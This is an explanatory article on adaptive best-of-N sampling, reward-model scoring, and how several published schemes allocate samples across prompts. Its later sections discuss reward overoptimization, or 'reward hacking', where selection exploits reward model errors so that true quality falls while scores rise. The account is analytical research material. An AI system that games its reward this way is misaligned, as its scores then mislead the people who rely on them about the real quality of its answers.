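# Adaptive best-of-N sampling and reward model overestimation

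## What are best-of-N sampling, reward models and adaptive sampling?

Best-of-N sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model generates N answers to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The plain version uses the same N for every prompt, while adaptive versions let N vary between prompts.

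Suppose we have 64 samples to divide between two prompts. The first asks for a short story, and the reward model gives its answers widely different scores, with a standard deviation (the reward spread) of 2 points. The second asks how many kilometres there are in five miles, and most of its answers get similar scores, with a spread of 0.5 points. An even split gives each prompt 32 samples. But a lucky draw raises the score more on the first prompt, so an adaptive scheme might give 48 samples to the story and 16 to the conversion.

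Giving extra samples to a prompt with a wide range of scores makes sense if the stories really differ in quality, because more samples will probably turn up a better one. But if the reward model is bad at judging stories, much of the range consists of its errors, and the extra samples go to the prompt where a high score is the least reliable sign of quality. The question is whether adaptive sampling tends to find the prompts with the most room for improvement or the ones where the reward model most overestimates quality.

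### How a reward model learns its scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. It learns from comparisons in which people pick the answer they prefer from two answers to the same prompt. Picking an answer is much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

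To turn these choices into scores, developers typically rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

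The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If we added ten points to the score of every story and left the conversion answers alone, none of the predicted preferences would change, because nobody compared a story with a unit conversion. The new scores would fit the training data as well as the old ones. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, makes the same point about poems and code. If the data contain comparisons only within each domain, they give no basis for comparisons across domains. The network will still assign some general level to each prompt, but the human choices do not determine that level.

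Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, generated 960 answers to each of 100 prompts and found that the median score varied strongly between prompts. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a language model may answer some prompts better than others, but the scores alone can't show how much. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, conclude that raw scores are not comparable across prompts.

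Adding ten points to every story's score also adds ten points to the best story's score, however many samples the system draws, so the budget split with the highest total score stays the same. Arbitrary score levels therefore don't affect a rule that compares expected improvements, but they can distort a rule that stops at the same fixed score on every prompt.

The size of the gaps is a harder problem, because under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap expresses how predictably people prefer one answer to another, not how much better that answer is. If nearly everyone prefers the conversion that rounds to two decimal places, the formula implies a large gap, even if the difference hardly matters to anyone. A difference in spread between two prompts may therefore partly reflect how much the annotators agreed on each.

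### Proxy reward and true reward

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure, such as correctness or helpfulness, is the true reward. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and say that proxies are imperfect because good human labels are scarce and goals like safety are hard to reduce to a number.

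In ordinary use, people need a proxy because they don't know the true reward of an answer. In experiments on mathematics and code, researchers can determine it by checking the answer. For open-ended tasks, they often use a stronger reward model, called the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement and test how well a weaker model works as its proxy.

Overestimation is the amount by which an answer's proxy reward exceeds its true reward. Both rewards must be on the same scale, and because the proxy's zero point is arbitrary, it is simplest to measure each reward relative to its average across answers to the same prompt. If an answer's proxy reward is three points above average and its true reward is one point above average, the proxy overestimates the answer by two points.

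Best-of-N sampling selects a response using only the proxy's scores. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) note in *AdaBoN* that N may have to be as large as 10,000 to compete with methods that retrain the model. Developers also use best-of-N to produce training data, as Meta did for Llama 2, so its selection errors can carry over into later models.

### How the highest score grows with N

If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, a short formula gives the average highest score among N answers:

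expected highest score = mean + spread × E(N)

Here E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It has no simple exact expression, but a University of Washington table covers samples of up to 39, and the web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values for N up to 200. For large N, E(N) grows roughly like √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. That expression is an upper bound on E(N) and a poor approximation when N is small.

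| N | E(N) | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 2 samples to 8 raises the expected maximum by 0.86 standard deviations, but a similar gain starting from 64 samples requires going to 1,000.

By this formula, with 32 samples each, the best story scores on average 2 × 2.07 = 4.14 points above the mean story, and the best conversion scores 0.5 × 2.07 = 1.03 points above the mean conversion, for a total of 5.17. With 48 samples for the story and 16 for the conversion, the story gains 0.33 points to reach 4.47 and the conversion loses 0.15 to reach 0.88, for a total of 5.35. No other split of the 64 samples does noticeably better. The improvement is only about 3%, despite the fourfold difference in spread, because of those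 diminishing returns.

Adaptive allocation lets a best-of-N system move samples from prompts where another draw is expected to help little to prompts where it would help more, based on the scores seen so far or on a prediction. People want this because a fixed N wastes computation on easy requests, such as the simple fact lookups that Jacobson and colleagues mention, while hard requests could still benefit from more.

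The formula can work at large N even if only the upper tail of the scores, meaning the rare highest scores, follows a normal curve. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) completed each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times and scored the results. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail followed a normal curve closely. In such cases, the formula must use the mean and spread of the normal curve that fits the tail, which may differ from those of all the scores.

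Raman and colleagues looked at 12 pairings of a language model with a reward model and found score distributions that were mostly smooth but sometimes skewed or with several peaks. For most pairings, their allocation method did worse with a fitted normal curve than with a more flexible estimate. The formula is best treated as a good first approximation for reward models with continuous scores, and it does not apply to scores that can only be pass or fail.

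### Measuring how hard the selection pushes

Best-of-N changes which answers users see. Answers that the language model gives once in a hundred tries may become common if the reward model likes them. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, then average over the answers that the selection returns. A value of zero means that selection has changed nothing. The standard formula for best-of-N is

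KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.20 for N = 8, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000.

Many papers have used this formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, which doubles its probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

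Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that equality requires that no two answers share a score and that the scores form a continuum. Real models have finitely many answers of limited length, so equality never holds exactly. For long answers the difference is tiny, because the same text almost never comes up twice. By a bound from Beirami and colleagues, if no single answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.01 at N = 64. But short answers can repeat often. A model that writes "about 8 km" half the time is close to the counterexample, and there the formula can overstate the shift several times over.

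The formula depends only on N, not on the reward spread or the reward model's accuracy, so it measures how strongly selection acts but not whether the result is any good. In the two-prompt case, moving from 32 samples each to 48 and 16 changes the formula's value from 2.50 on both prompts to 2.89 for the story and 1.84 for the conversion. Mroueh uses this quantity to limit the average gain in proxy reward, which is at most the spread times √(2 KL) as long as extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. For N = 64 the limit is 2.52 standard deviations, not far above the 2.34 in the table.

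### The winner's curse

The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even when each estimate is right on average. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bid wins and tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's worth. Khalaf and colleagues apply the idea to best-of-N, where the answers take the place of the bidders.

For example, suppose two answers both have a true reward of 5, and the reward model scores each one either a point too high or a point too low, with equal probability and independently. Each score is unbiased, but the higher of the two is 6 unless both errors are negative, which happens one time in four. The higher score therefore averages ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 4 = 5.5, half a point above the true reward.

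Overestimation grows with the number of samples. Suppose that every answer still has a true reward of 5 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then overestimates the selected answer by E(N) on average, which is 1.42 points with 8 samples, 2.34 with 64 and 3.24 with 1,000. The increase comes from selecting the largest of more errors, since the reward model is equally accurate in each case.

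Sampling achieves nothing in these examples because all the answers are equally good. Suppose instead that true rewards also vary, normally with a standard deviation of 1 and independently of the errors. Proxy rewards then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and the best of 8 scores 2.01 points above the mean on average. Half of that is real improvement and half is overestimation, because true reward and error contribute equally to the variance. With 64 samples, each half grows to 1.66. The winner's curse therefore does not by itself make further sampling harmful, since users get a better answer even though its score overestimates it by more. For true reward to decline, the errors would have to be distributed differently or depend on true reward.

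With 48 samples, the story prompt's best score is 4.47 points above the mean. If the 2-point spread in scores is all quality, the chosen story is 4.47 points better than average. If the spread is all error, the chosen story is no better than a random draw, and its score overestimates its quality by 4.47 points, up from 4.14 under the even split. In that case, taking 16 samples from the conversion prompt also lowers the total gain in true reward across the two prompts from 1.03 to 0.88, assuming the conversion prompt's scores are accurate. A rule based only on scores would divide the budget the same way in both cases, because the story's scores have the same distribution.

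## How do adaptive schemes decide which prompts get more samples?

Most adaptive schemes estimate each prompt's marginal gain, which is how much one more sample would raise the prompt's expected best score. If we knew every marginal gain, we could easily divide a fixed budget with a greedy rule, giving out samples one at a time, each to the prompt where it adds the most.

Suppose the scores are normal, with a spread of 2 points for the story prompt and 0.5 for the conversion prompt. After one sample each, a second story adds 1.13 points on average, a third 0.56, a fourth 0.37 and a fifth 0.27, while a second conversion adds 0.28. The greedy rule therefore draws three more stories before a second conversion, and after 64 samples it is close to the split of 48 stories and 16 conversions.

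A rule based only on the next sample's expected gain doesn't miss larger expected gains later, because they never grow as sampling continues. A new answer helps only by the amount its score exceeds the best so far, and that best score never falls. Raman and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution of scores with a finite mean.

Nobody knows in advance how much extra samples would improve the result for each prompt, and measuring this precisely could take more samples than the scheme is meant to save. The schemes differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

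### Predicting the gain from the prompt alone

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, estimate the gains before generating any answers. They train a small network to predict the marginal gain of the first sample, the second, and so on from the language model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt. In a second version, they lightly fine-tune the language model itself to make the same prediction. The training data are prompts for which they have already generated and scored 8 answers each for chat, 100 for code and 128 for mathematics.

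The greedy rule divides the budget across a batch of prompts according to their predicted gains. For prompts that arrive one by one, the researchers prepare a lookup table instead. They sort a held-out set of prompts into bins by predicted gain, work out the best budget for each bin, and give every new prompt the budget of its bin.

On tasks where an answer either passes or fails, the network only has to predict one number, the chance p that a single answer passes. The gain from the b-th sample is then

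p × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

which is the chance that all earlier samples fail and this one passes. For an easy problem with p = 0.9, the first three samples add 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009. For a hard one with p = 0.1, they add 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. A small budget therefore goes mostly to easy problems, and a large one mostly to hard problems, where the gain stays almost level for a long time. Damani and colleagues saw this shift in both code and mathematics.

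The slow decline makes the rule sensitive to small prediction errors. If a problem is impossible but the network predicts a 1% chance of success, the first sample has a predicted gain of 0.01 and the fiftieth still has 0.006. A problem that the model solves half the time has a gain of only 0.004 on its eighth sample. The greedy rule would therefore spend 94 samples on the impossible problem before giving the solvable one an eighth.

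Something like this happened in the code experiment, where all of the model's samples failed on half of the problems. At large budgets, greedy allocation did worse than giving every problem the same number of samples. The lookup table did better than equal allocation at every budget, because it grouped impossible problems with difficult ones and so limited how many samples any one of them could receive. In the mathematics experiment, where all samples failed on only 5% of the problems, both methods matched equal allocation with 25–50% fewer samples once the average budget reached 8 per problem. Both experiments used correctness checks instead of a reward model, so the wasted samples came entirely from errors in the predicted gains.

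For chat, Damani and colleagues used a reward model to train the predictor and to measure the results. They allowed at most 8 samples per prompt because scores levelled off quickly. On ordinary user conversations, adaptive allocation reached the same average proxy reward with 0–10% fewer samples, and perfect knowledge of the gains would have saved only 15–25%. When they kept only the prompts in the lowest and highest tenths by variance of proxy reward, the saving rose to 25–40%. Predicting the gain for chat is therefore probably largely a matter of recognising which prompts have a wide reward spread.

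### AdaBoN: pilot samples and a greedy split

A trained predictor has to be retrained for each new language model or kind of task. AdaBoN, a method from Raman and colleagues, avoids this by first drawing some answers to each prompt, called pilot samples, and using their scores to estimate the gains from drawing more.

The researchers illustrate the idea with two pass-or-fail prompts that share 50 samples. Answers to prompt A pass 95% of the time, and answers to prompt B pass 5% of the time. If each prompt gets 25 samples, prompt A is almost certain to get a passing answer, but prompt B has a 28% chance of getting none. On average, 1.72 of the 2 prompts get a passing answer.

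The adaptive version first draws 10 samples for each prompt. If only one prompt has a passing answer, the remaining 30 samples go to the other. Prompt A nearly always passes in its first 10 samples, so prompt B can receive 40 in all, which cuts its chance of failure to 13% and raises the expected number of prompts with a passing answer to 1.87.

Prompt A has a pass rate of 95% and prompt B has a pass rate of 5%, so their scores have the same standard deviation, about 0.22. The adaptive scheme gives more samples to prompt B because its best score is still zero and can still improve. The advantage over an even split shrinks as the budget grows, since splitting 100 samples evenly already gives an expected combined best score of 1.92 out of 2.

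With continuous scores, a prompt never simply passes, and AdaBoN needs an estimate of the whole distribution. It works as follows:

1. Draw the same number of pilot samples for every prompt and score them.
2. For each prompt, build a kernel density estimate. This places a small bell curve on each observed score and adds the curves together, which gives a smooth distribution without assuming any particular overall shape.
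3. Simulate further draws from that distribution and work out how high the best score would be, on average, after one more sample, two more, and so on. The best pilot score counts as already in hand.
4. Divide the remaining budget greedily according to these simulated gains, and generate all the remaining answers at once.

The simulation makes no calls to the language model and takes about a tenth of a second. The scheme samples answers in only two rounds, which keeps waiting times down.

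In the main experiments, Raman and colleagues used batches of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt, or 600 per batch. They used three quarters of this budget for the pilot, which gave each prompt 90 samples. The greedy rule allocated only the remaining 150, so a prompt could receive between 90 and 240 samples in total.

The AdaBoN experiments covered 12 pairings of four language models with three reward models, on 50 batches drawn from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for testing chat models. AdaBoN's win rate on a batch was how often the sum of its five best scores, one per prompt, beat the sum from an even split, with ties counting half. The median batch had a win rate between 54% and 62%, depending on the pairing, and a few batches reached 70%. For every pairing, the win rate was above 50% on at least 76% of the batches. AdaBoN also did about as well as an even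 split with a 20% larger budget. It did better with larger batches because they offer more chances to move samples between prompts.

Each comparison adds up raw scores from five prompts, so a prompt whose scores vary widely has more influence on which allocation wins. When Raman and colleagues compared results on each prompt separately, AdaBoN matched or beat the even split only 51–52% of the time.

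AdaBoN did clearly worse with one pairing, in which the reward model ArmoRM scored answers from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The score distributions usually had a long tail of bad answers and many answers crowded near the top. More samples then add little on any prompt, so reallocating them doesn't help much. On prompts from a safety dataset, AdaBoN beat the even split on only 38% of batches.

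### Why reward spread alone is a poor guide

The formula for normal scores suggests a simpler method, which is to give more samples to prompts with a larger reward spread. Raman and colleagues tested this by keeping the 90 pilot samples and dividing the rest in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's pilot scores. The method did no better than an even split, with median win rates of 48–50%. AdaBoN beat it for all 12 pairings, with medians between 54% and 60%.

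One likely reason is that a standard deviation counts terrible answers as much as excellent ones, although only the excellent ones can raise the best score. Another likely reason is that it doesn't reflect the best score already found in the pilot. A wide spread means a large expected gain before any sampling, but after 90 samples, one of them may already have a score that is very hard to beat, and the expected gain is then small even if the spread is wide.

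AdaBoN tends to favour prompts with several good answers close together at the top over prompts with a single outlier. This is because it simulates further draws from a kernel density estimate of the pilot scores. If one of 90 pilot scores lies far above the rest, a simulated draw can beat it only by landing in the upper half of the bell curve centred on that score, a 1 in 180 chance. If three scores tie for the top, the chance is three times as large.

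Li and colleagues object that kernel density estimates extrapolate badly beyond the scores already seen. This may not matter much with 90 pilot samples and at most 150 more, but it matters more if a scheme has to predict the scores of several hundred more samples from a few dozen.

### Scaling-Law Guided search: extrapolating the upper tail

Scaling-Law Guided search, the method of Li and colleagues, uses that kind of guess to divide a single prompt's samples among different openings for the answer. The language model first writes several openings, each 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The search then tries to identify the opening whose continuations could reach the highest score, and uses the rest of the budget to continue that opening.

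For each opening, the method generates a number of complete answers, scores them and keeps only the top tenth of the scores. It assumes that these come from the upper end of a normal curve. In any normal distribution, the top tenth has a mean about 1.75 standard deviations above the centre, and its own standard deviation is about 0.41 times that of the whole. From the mean and standard deviation of the top scores, we can therefore work back to the full curve:

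spread = standard deviation of top scores / 0.41

centre = mean of top scores − 1.75 × spread

predicted maximum = centre + spread × E(N)

The last line is the formula for the expected highest score, with the fitted values in place of the true ones. N is the full budget, although part of it has already gone into the pilot. For N = 1,000, where E(N) is 3.24, the three lines reduce to one:

predicted maximum = mean of top scores + 3.6 × standard deviation of top scores

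With that budget, the published schedule uses eight openings with 65 pilot samples each, 520 in total. The opening with the highest predicted maximum then gets the remaining 480 samples, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer overall.

The implementation adds a preliminary round at every budget in the schedule. It generates complete answers, 65 in this case, and uses the openings of the eight highest-scoring ones. If these answers count towards the 1,000 and the pilot does not reuse them, only 415 samples remain for the last step. Either way, an opening is considered only if it produces a high-scoring answer.

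The top tenth of 65 scores is only about seven numbers, and the formula multiplies their standard deviation by 3.6. If the top seven scores for one opening are evenly spaced from 5.0 to 5.6, the predicted maximum is 6.0. Raising only the best score by one point, to 6.6, raises the predicted maximum to 7.2. Li and colleagues prove that the forecast's error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of pilot samples if the tail is normal, but at 65 samples, one lucky answer can still determine which opening gets the remaining budget.

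Choosing an opening by the tail of its scores can give a different result from choosing by the average. An opening with a mean score of 5 and a spread of 0.5 has an expected maximum of 6.6 over 1,000 samples. An opening with a mean of 4 and a spread of 1 has an expected maximum of 7.2, even though its typical answer is worse.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. They compared their method with a version that chose the opening with the highest mean score. With 500 samples per problem, the best scores added up to 91.2 when they selected by predicted maximum and 61.5 by mean, a difference of about one point of proxy reward per problem.

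The search reached a total of 120.2 with the same model, against 92.9 for ordinary best-of-N with 1,000 samples. For a stronger model with seven billion parameters, the advantage was much smaller, at 256.0 against 247.1. Some other totals in the paper are inconsistent with these. One passage gives the small model 133.9 at 500 samples, which is higher than its total at 1,000 and far above the 91.2 in the comparison with selection by mean. The paper's claim that the search matches best-of-N with half the samples relies on totals from that passage, so it is less well supported than the claim that the search reaches higher scores.

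The method can also help when every opening has the same spread, because some openings still have better continuations on average. In a model with normal scores, Li and colleagues show that for large enough budgets, the search with N samples does at least as well as best-of-N with N^(1+γ) samples. γ depends on how much of the variation comes from the opening and how much from the continuation. If they contribute equally, γ is 1/8, so 1,000 samples would do about as well as 2,400 with best-of-N. The advantage disappears if either contributes nothing.

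The paper describes how the same tail fit could divide a sampling budget between separate prompts, but its experiments cover only openings within a single prompt.

### Stopping when another draw is not worth its cost

AdaBoN needs a batch of prompts because it divides samples among them. A stopping rule can handle one prompt at a time because it continues sampling only while the expected gain from another sample exceeds a threshold.

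Kalayci and colleagues take their rule from the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. Someone faces several closed boxes, pays a fee to open each one, and may keep only the best prize found. If all the prizes come from the same known distribution, the best strategy is to keep opening boxes until a prize reaches a threshold called the fair cap. The fair cap is set so that a new prize would exceed it by an average amount equal to the fee, counting shortfalls as zero. In best-of-N sampling, each answer is a box and its score is the prize.

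If each sample carries a penalty of 0.01 points of proxy reward, the fair cap for the story prompt is 4.38 points above its mean reward, and reaching it takes 70 draws on average. The fair cap for the conversion prompt is 0.83 points above its mean, and reaching it takes about 21 draws. The story prompt gets more than three times as many samples because its rewards vary more, even though each prompt is handled separately, without a shared budget.

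In practice the distribution of scores is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate it while sampling. After a minimum number of draws, they raise e to the power of each score, as the Bradley–Terry formula does, and fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median. They deliberately bias their estimate of the fair cap upwards, so the rule tends to continue sampling when there is little data.

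To make scores comparable across prompts, they also replace the raw score with an acceptance rate. The benchmark is the estimated 99th percentile of scores for that prompt. An answer at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1. For an answer below it, the rate is twice the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer that answer to one at the benchmark. An answer one point below the benchmark has a rate of 0.54, and an answer three points below has a rate of 0.09.

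This removes the effect of the scores' arbitrary level but not the effect of their spread. After 8 samples, the best conversion is typically about 0.45 points below its benchmark, which gives an acceptance rate of 0.78. The best story is typically 1.8 points below its benchmark, which gives a rate of 0.28, so the rule still favors continuing with the story.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the rule on 200 prompts, with four language models and two reward models. They compared it with best-of-N, setting N for each prompt to the average number of samples the rule had used on that prompt. For most settings of the per-sample penalty, the adaptive rule found the higher score in more than 54% of comparisons. In a version where the user sets a target acceptance rate, the rule reached targets of 0.75 or more with 15–35% fewer samples than a fixed N, and the reduction grew as the target rose.

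In the win-rate test, both methods had the same average budget on each prompt, so the advantage came from stopping after a lucky draw and continuing after unlucky ones, not from moving samples between prompts. Adaptive sampling can therefore save computation even if it never favours one kind of prompt over another.

### BEACON and the effect of an early high score

In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a stopping rule that assumes scores are normally distributed with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The rule draws three answers, estimates both quantities, and updates the estimates after each further draw. It calculates how many standard deviations the best score lies above the mean, then looks up the value of continuing from that position in a precomputed table. It draws another answer if this value is greater than the penalty per sample divided by the estimated standard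 deviation.

A wider spread of scores prolongs sampling because it makes the best score look less exceptional and the compute for another sample look smaller by comparison. Wan and colleagues also replace extremely low scores with the current mean before updating, so that one terrible answer doesn't inflate the estimated spread. They leave extremely high scores unchanged.

An unusually high score among the first three samples makes BEACON more likely to continue, because it raises the estimate of how widely scores vary. Suppose the first three scores are 0, 0 and some positive number x. Under the updating formulas, the best score is always exactly one estimated spread above the mean, whether x is 0.3 or 3. But the estimated spread is ten times as large when x is 3, so the penalty for each further sample is ten times smaller relative to the spread. Later, when the estimated spread is more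 stable, a high score usually ends the search.

BEACON used an average of 6.5 samples per problem when Qwen2.5-7B answered mathematics problems with a limit of 32 samples. Its mean best score was 1.78 in standardised units, compared with 1.85 when all 32 samples were drawn. With a smaller Llama model, BEACON used an average of 15.8 samples, partly because that model's answers were less consistent. Wan and colleagues note that BEACON's stopping rule is optimal only if the reward model's scores are accurate, and that systematic errors could make it stop at the wrong time.

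### Converting scores to percentiles

All of the stopping rules so far draw more samples for prompts with widely spread scores. Jacobson and colleagues remove this tendency by replacing each score with its percentile among the answers the language model would give to the same prompt. An answer at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of those answers, whether the scores are 0.01 points apart or 10.

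The method draws a first batch of answers and then decides whether to draw a second, and how large to make it. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, written as a fraction, the expected improvement from N more samples is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

For example, if the best answer so far is at the 90th percentile, 40 more samples raise its rank by an average of 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is already at the 99th, they raise it by only 0.002. With a penalty of 0.0003 per sample, 40 samples must gain more than 0.012 to be worth drawing, so only the first case justifies a second batch. The decision depends on how lucky the first batch was, and the same rule applies to the story prompt and the conversion prompt.

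The method also counts waiting time against further sampling. A slow first batch usually means the server is busy and the second batch will be slow too, so the method accepts a lower percentile. In one simulated setting, where waiting was heavily penalized and larger batches took proportionally longer, taking the measured delay into account raised the saving over best-of-40 from 9.9% to 28.2%. Where delay did not depend on batch size, there was almost nothing to save.

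Adaptive sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws even when all prompts look alike. Best-of-40 returns an answer at the 97.6th percentile on average. Drawing one answer at a time until one passes the 95.1st percentile gives the same average percentile with an average of 20.5 draws, or 49% fewer. Jacobson and colleagues found a 25% saving with only two batches and no penalty for waiting, assuming the true percentile of the best answer is known.

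The saving fell to 10% with estimated percentiles, because a first batch gives only a rough idea of where its best answer ranks. The researchers begin with the same exponential fit as Kalayci and colleagues, which tends to place the best answer too high, so they correct it with a model trained on other prompts. The fit is also sensitive to the scale of the scores. Because the researchers rescale the scores for all prompts by one shared constant, differences in spread between prompts may still affect the estimates.

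A method based on percentiles also discards differences in spread that come from real differences in quality, along with those that come from reward model errors. If the stories do vary more in quality than the conversions, moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile is worth more for a story, but the method treats the two improvements as equal.

### What attracts samples in each scheme

An unusually high score early on has very different effects in these schemes.

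| Scheme | What attracts samples | Effect of one unusually high score |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, chat | Large predicted gain, probably where spread is high | None, since the budget is set beforehand |
| Damani and colleagues, pass or fail | Predicted difficulty, once the budget is large | None, for the same reason |
| AdaBoN | A best score that further draws could easily beat | Usually fewer samples for that prompt |
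| Scaling-Law Guided search | A high predicted maximum | More samples for that opening |
| Kalayci and colleagues | A best score well below the prompt's estimated 99th percentile, which is more common when spread is high | Usually stops |
| BEACON | High spread, or a best score close to the mean | Can prolong sampling at the start, usually stops it later |
| Jacobson and colleagues | A best score at a low percentile | Usually stops |

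Scaling-Law Guided search most clearly allocates more samples where the upper tail of the reward distribution looks promising. AdaBoN does this to a lesser extent. It favors prompts where the top of the distribution suggests that more samples could improve the best score, but a high existing score reduces the allocation. The stopping rules mostly continue sampling when the best score so far is low, although two of them also continue longer when the scores are widely spread.

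The difference arises largely because some schemes divide samples among separate prompts, while others divide them among possible openings of an answer to one prompt. Each prompt needs its own answer, so a high score on one suggests that its search is nearly finished. Only one answer is needed from all the openings, so a high score suggests that more samples should go to that opening. If the reward model badly overestimates one answer, a stopping rule will probably return that answer at once, while Scaling-Law Guided search may generate hundreds more answers that begin the same way.

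## What happens to true quality as best-of-N draws more samples?

Moving samples to a prompt makes sense only if the extra answers do no harm there. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, each further sample raises true reward a little, even as overestimation grows. In experiments with learned reward models, however, true reward often rises over the first samples, peaks and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking. The turnover point is the number of samples at which true reward peaks.

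### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive at that scale. They used this six-billion-parameter model to score pairs of answers from a GPT-3 language model, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-N with each proxy and checked the gold scores of the answers it selected.

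For best-of-N, the average gold score followed a simple curve:

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which depends only on N. Gold reward is measured in standard deviations, and zero is the average for answers drawn without selection. The constant α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

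The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, and its height there is α²/(4β). The paper shows α and β only in graphs, so this example uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, which means a KL divergence of 4 and about 147 samples.

| N | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
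| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward curve is very flat near its peak. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of 147 lowers gold reward by only 5%, so modestly overshooting the peak wastes computation but does little harm to quality.

However, the peak's position is very sensitive to β, because the KL divergence at the peak is (α/(2β))² and N grows exponentially with KL divergence. The peak is at about 1,400 samples when β = 0.2 and at 43 when β = 0.3.

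Larger reward models had a smaller β, and both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of reward model size. The size of the language model mattered less. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Selection improved the larger model's answers by less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

The gold model is itself a stand-in for true quality, so this design measures only how poorly the proxy imitates the gold model. The researchers acknowledge that any difference between the human labels and what people really want would add to that error.

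### Why the curve bends

Gao and colleagues explain each part of the formula separately. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy's curve to independent noise. This noise slows the rise in gold reward but can't reverse it if the noise is normally distributed.

Something else must cause the decline, and they expect it to come mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may learn to reward length even when it no longer helps. Strong selection picks such answers because they score highest. This would also explain why β falls as reward models grow, if larger ones handle unfamiliar answers better. The experiments fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

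### How much selection the training data can support

More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on it. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to this question with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

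Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain in true reward, assuming that true rewards are normal:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The constant p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, so it reflects how much of the preference data carries over to that prompt. Even if all the data carries over (p = 1), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data-dependent part of the limit by only 37%.

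Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), stronger selection no longer raises the limit, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to pM. The model uses the same p for every prompt, but p probably varies between real prompts. A unit conversion may resemble many comparisons in the training data, while an unusual story request may resemble very few. If so, the useful number of samples is smaller for the story request, however widely its scores vary.

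This limit explains why gains level off, but not why true reward falls. In this model, true reward would never fall if the proxy scored each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so a decline requires a proxy that uses the data less well.

### Following true reward through the percentiles

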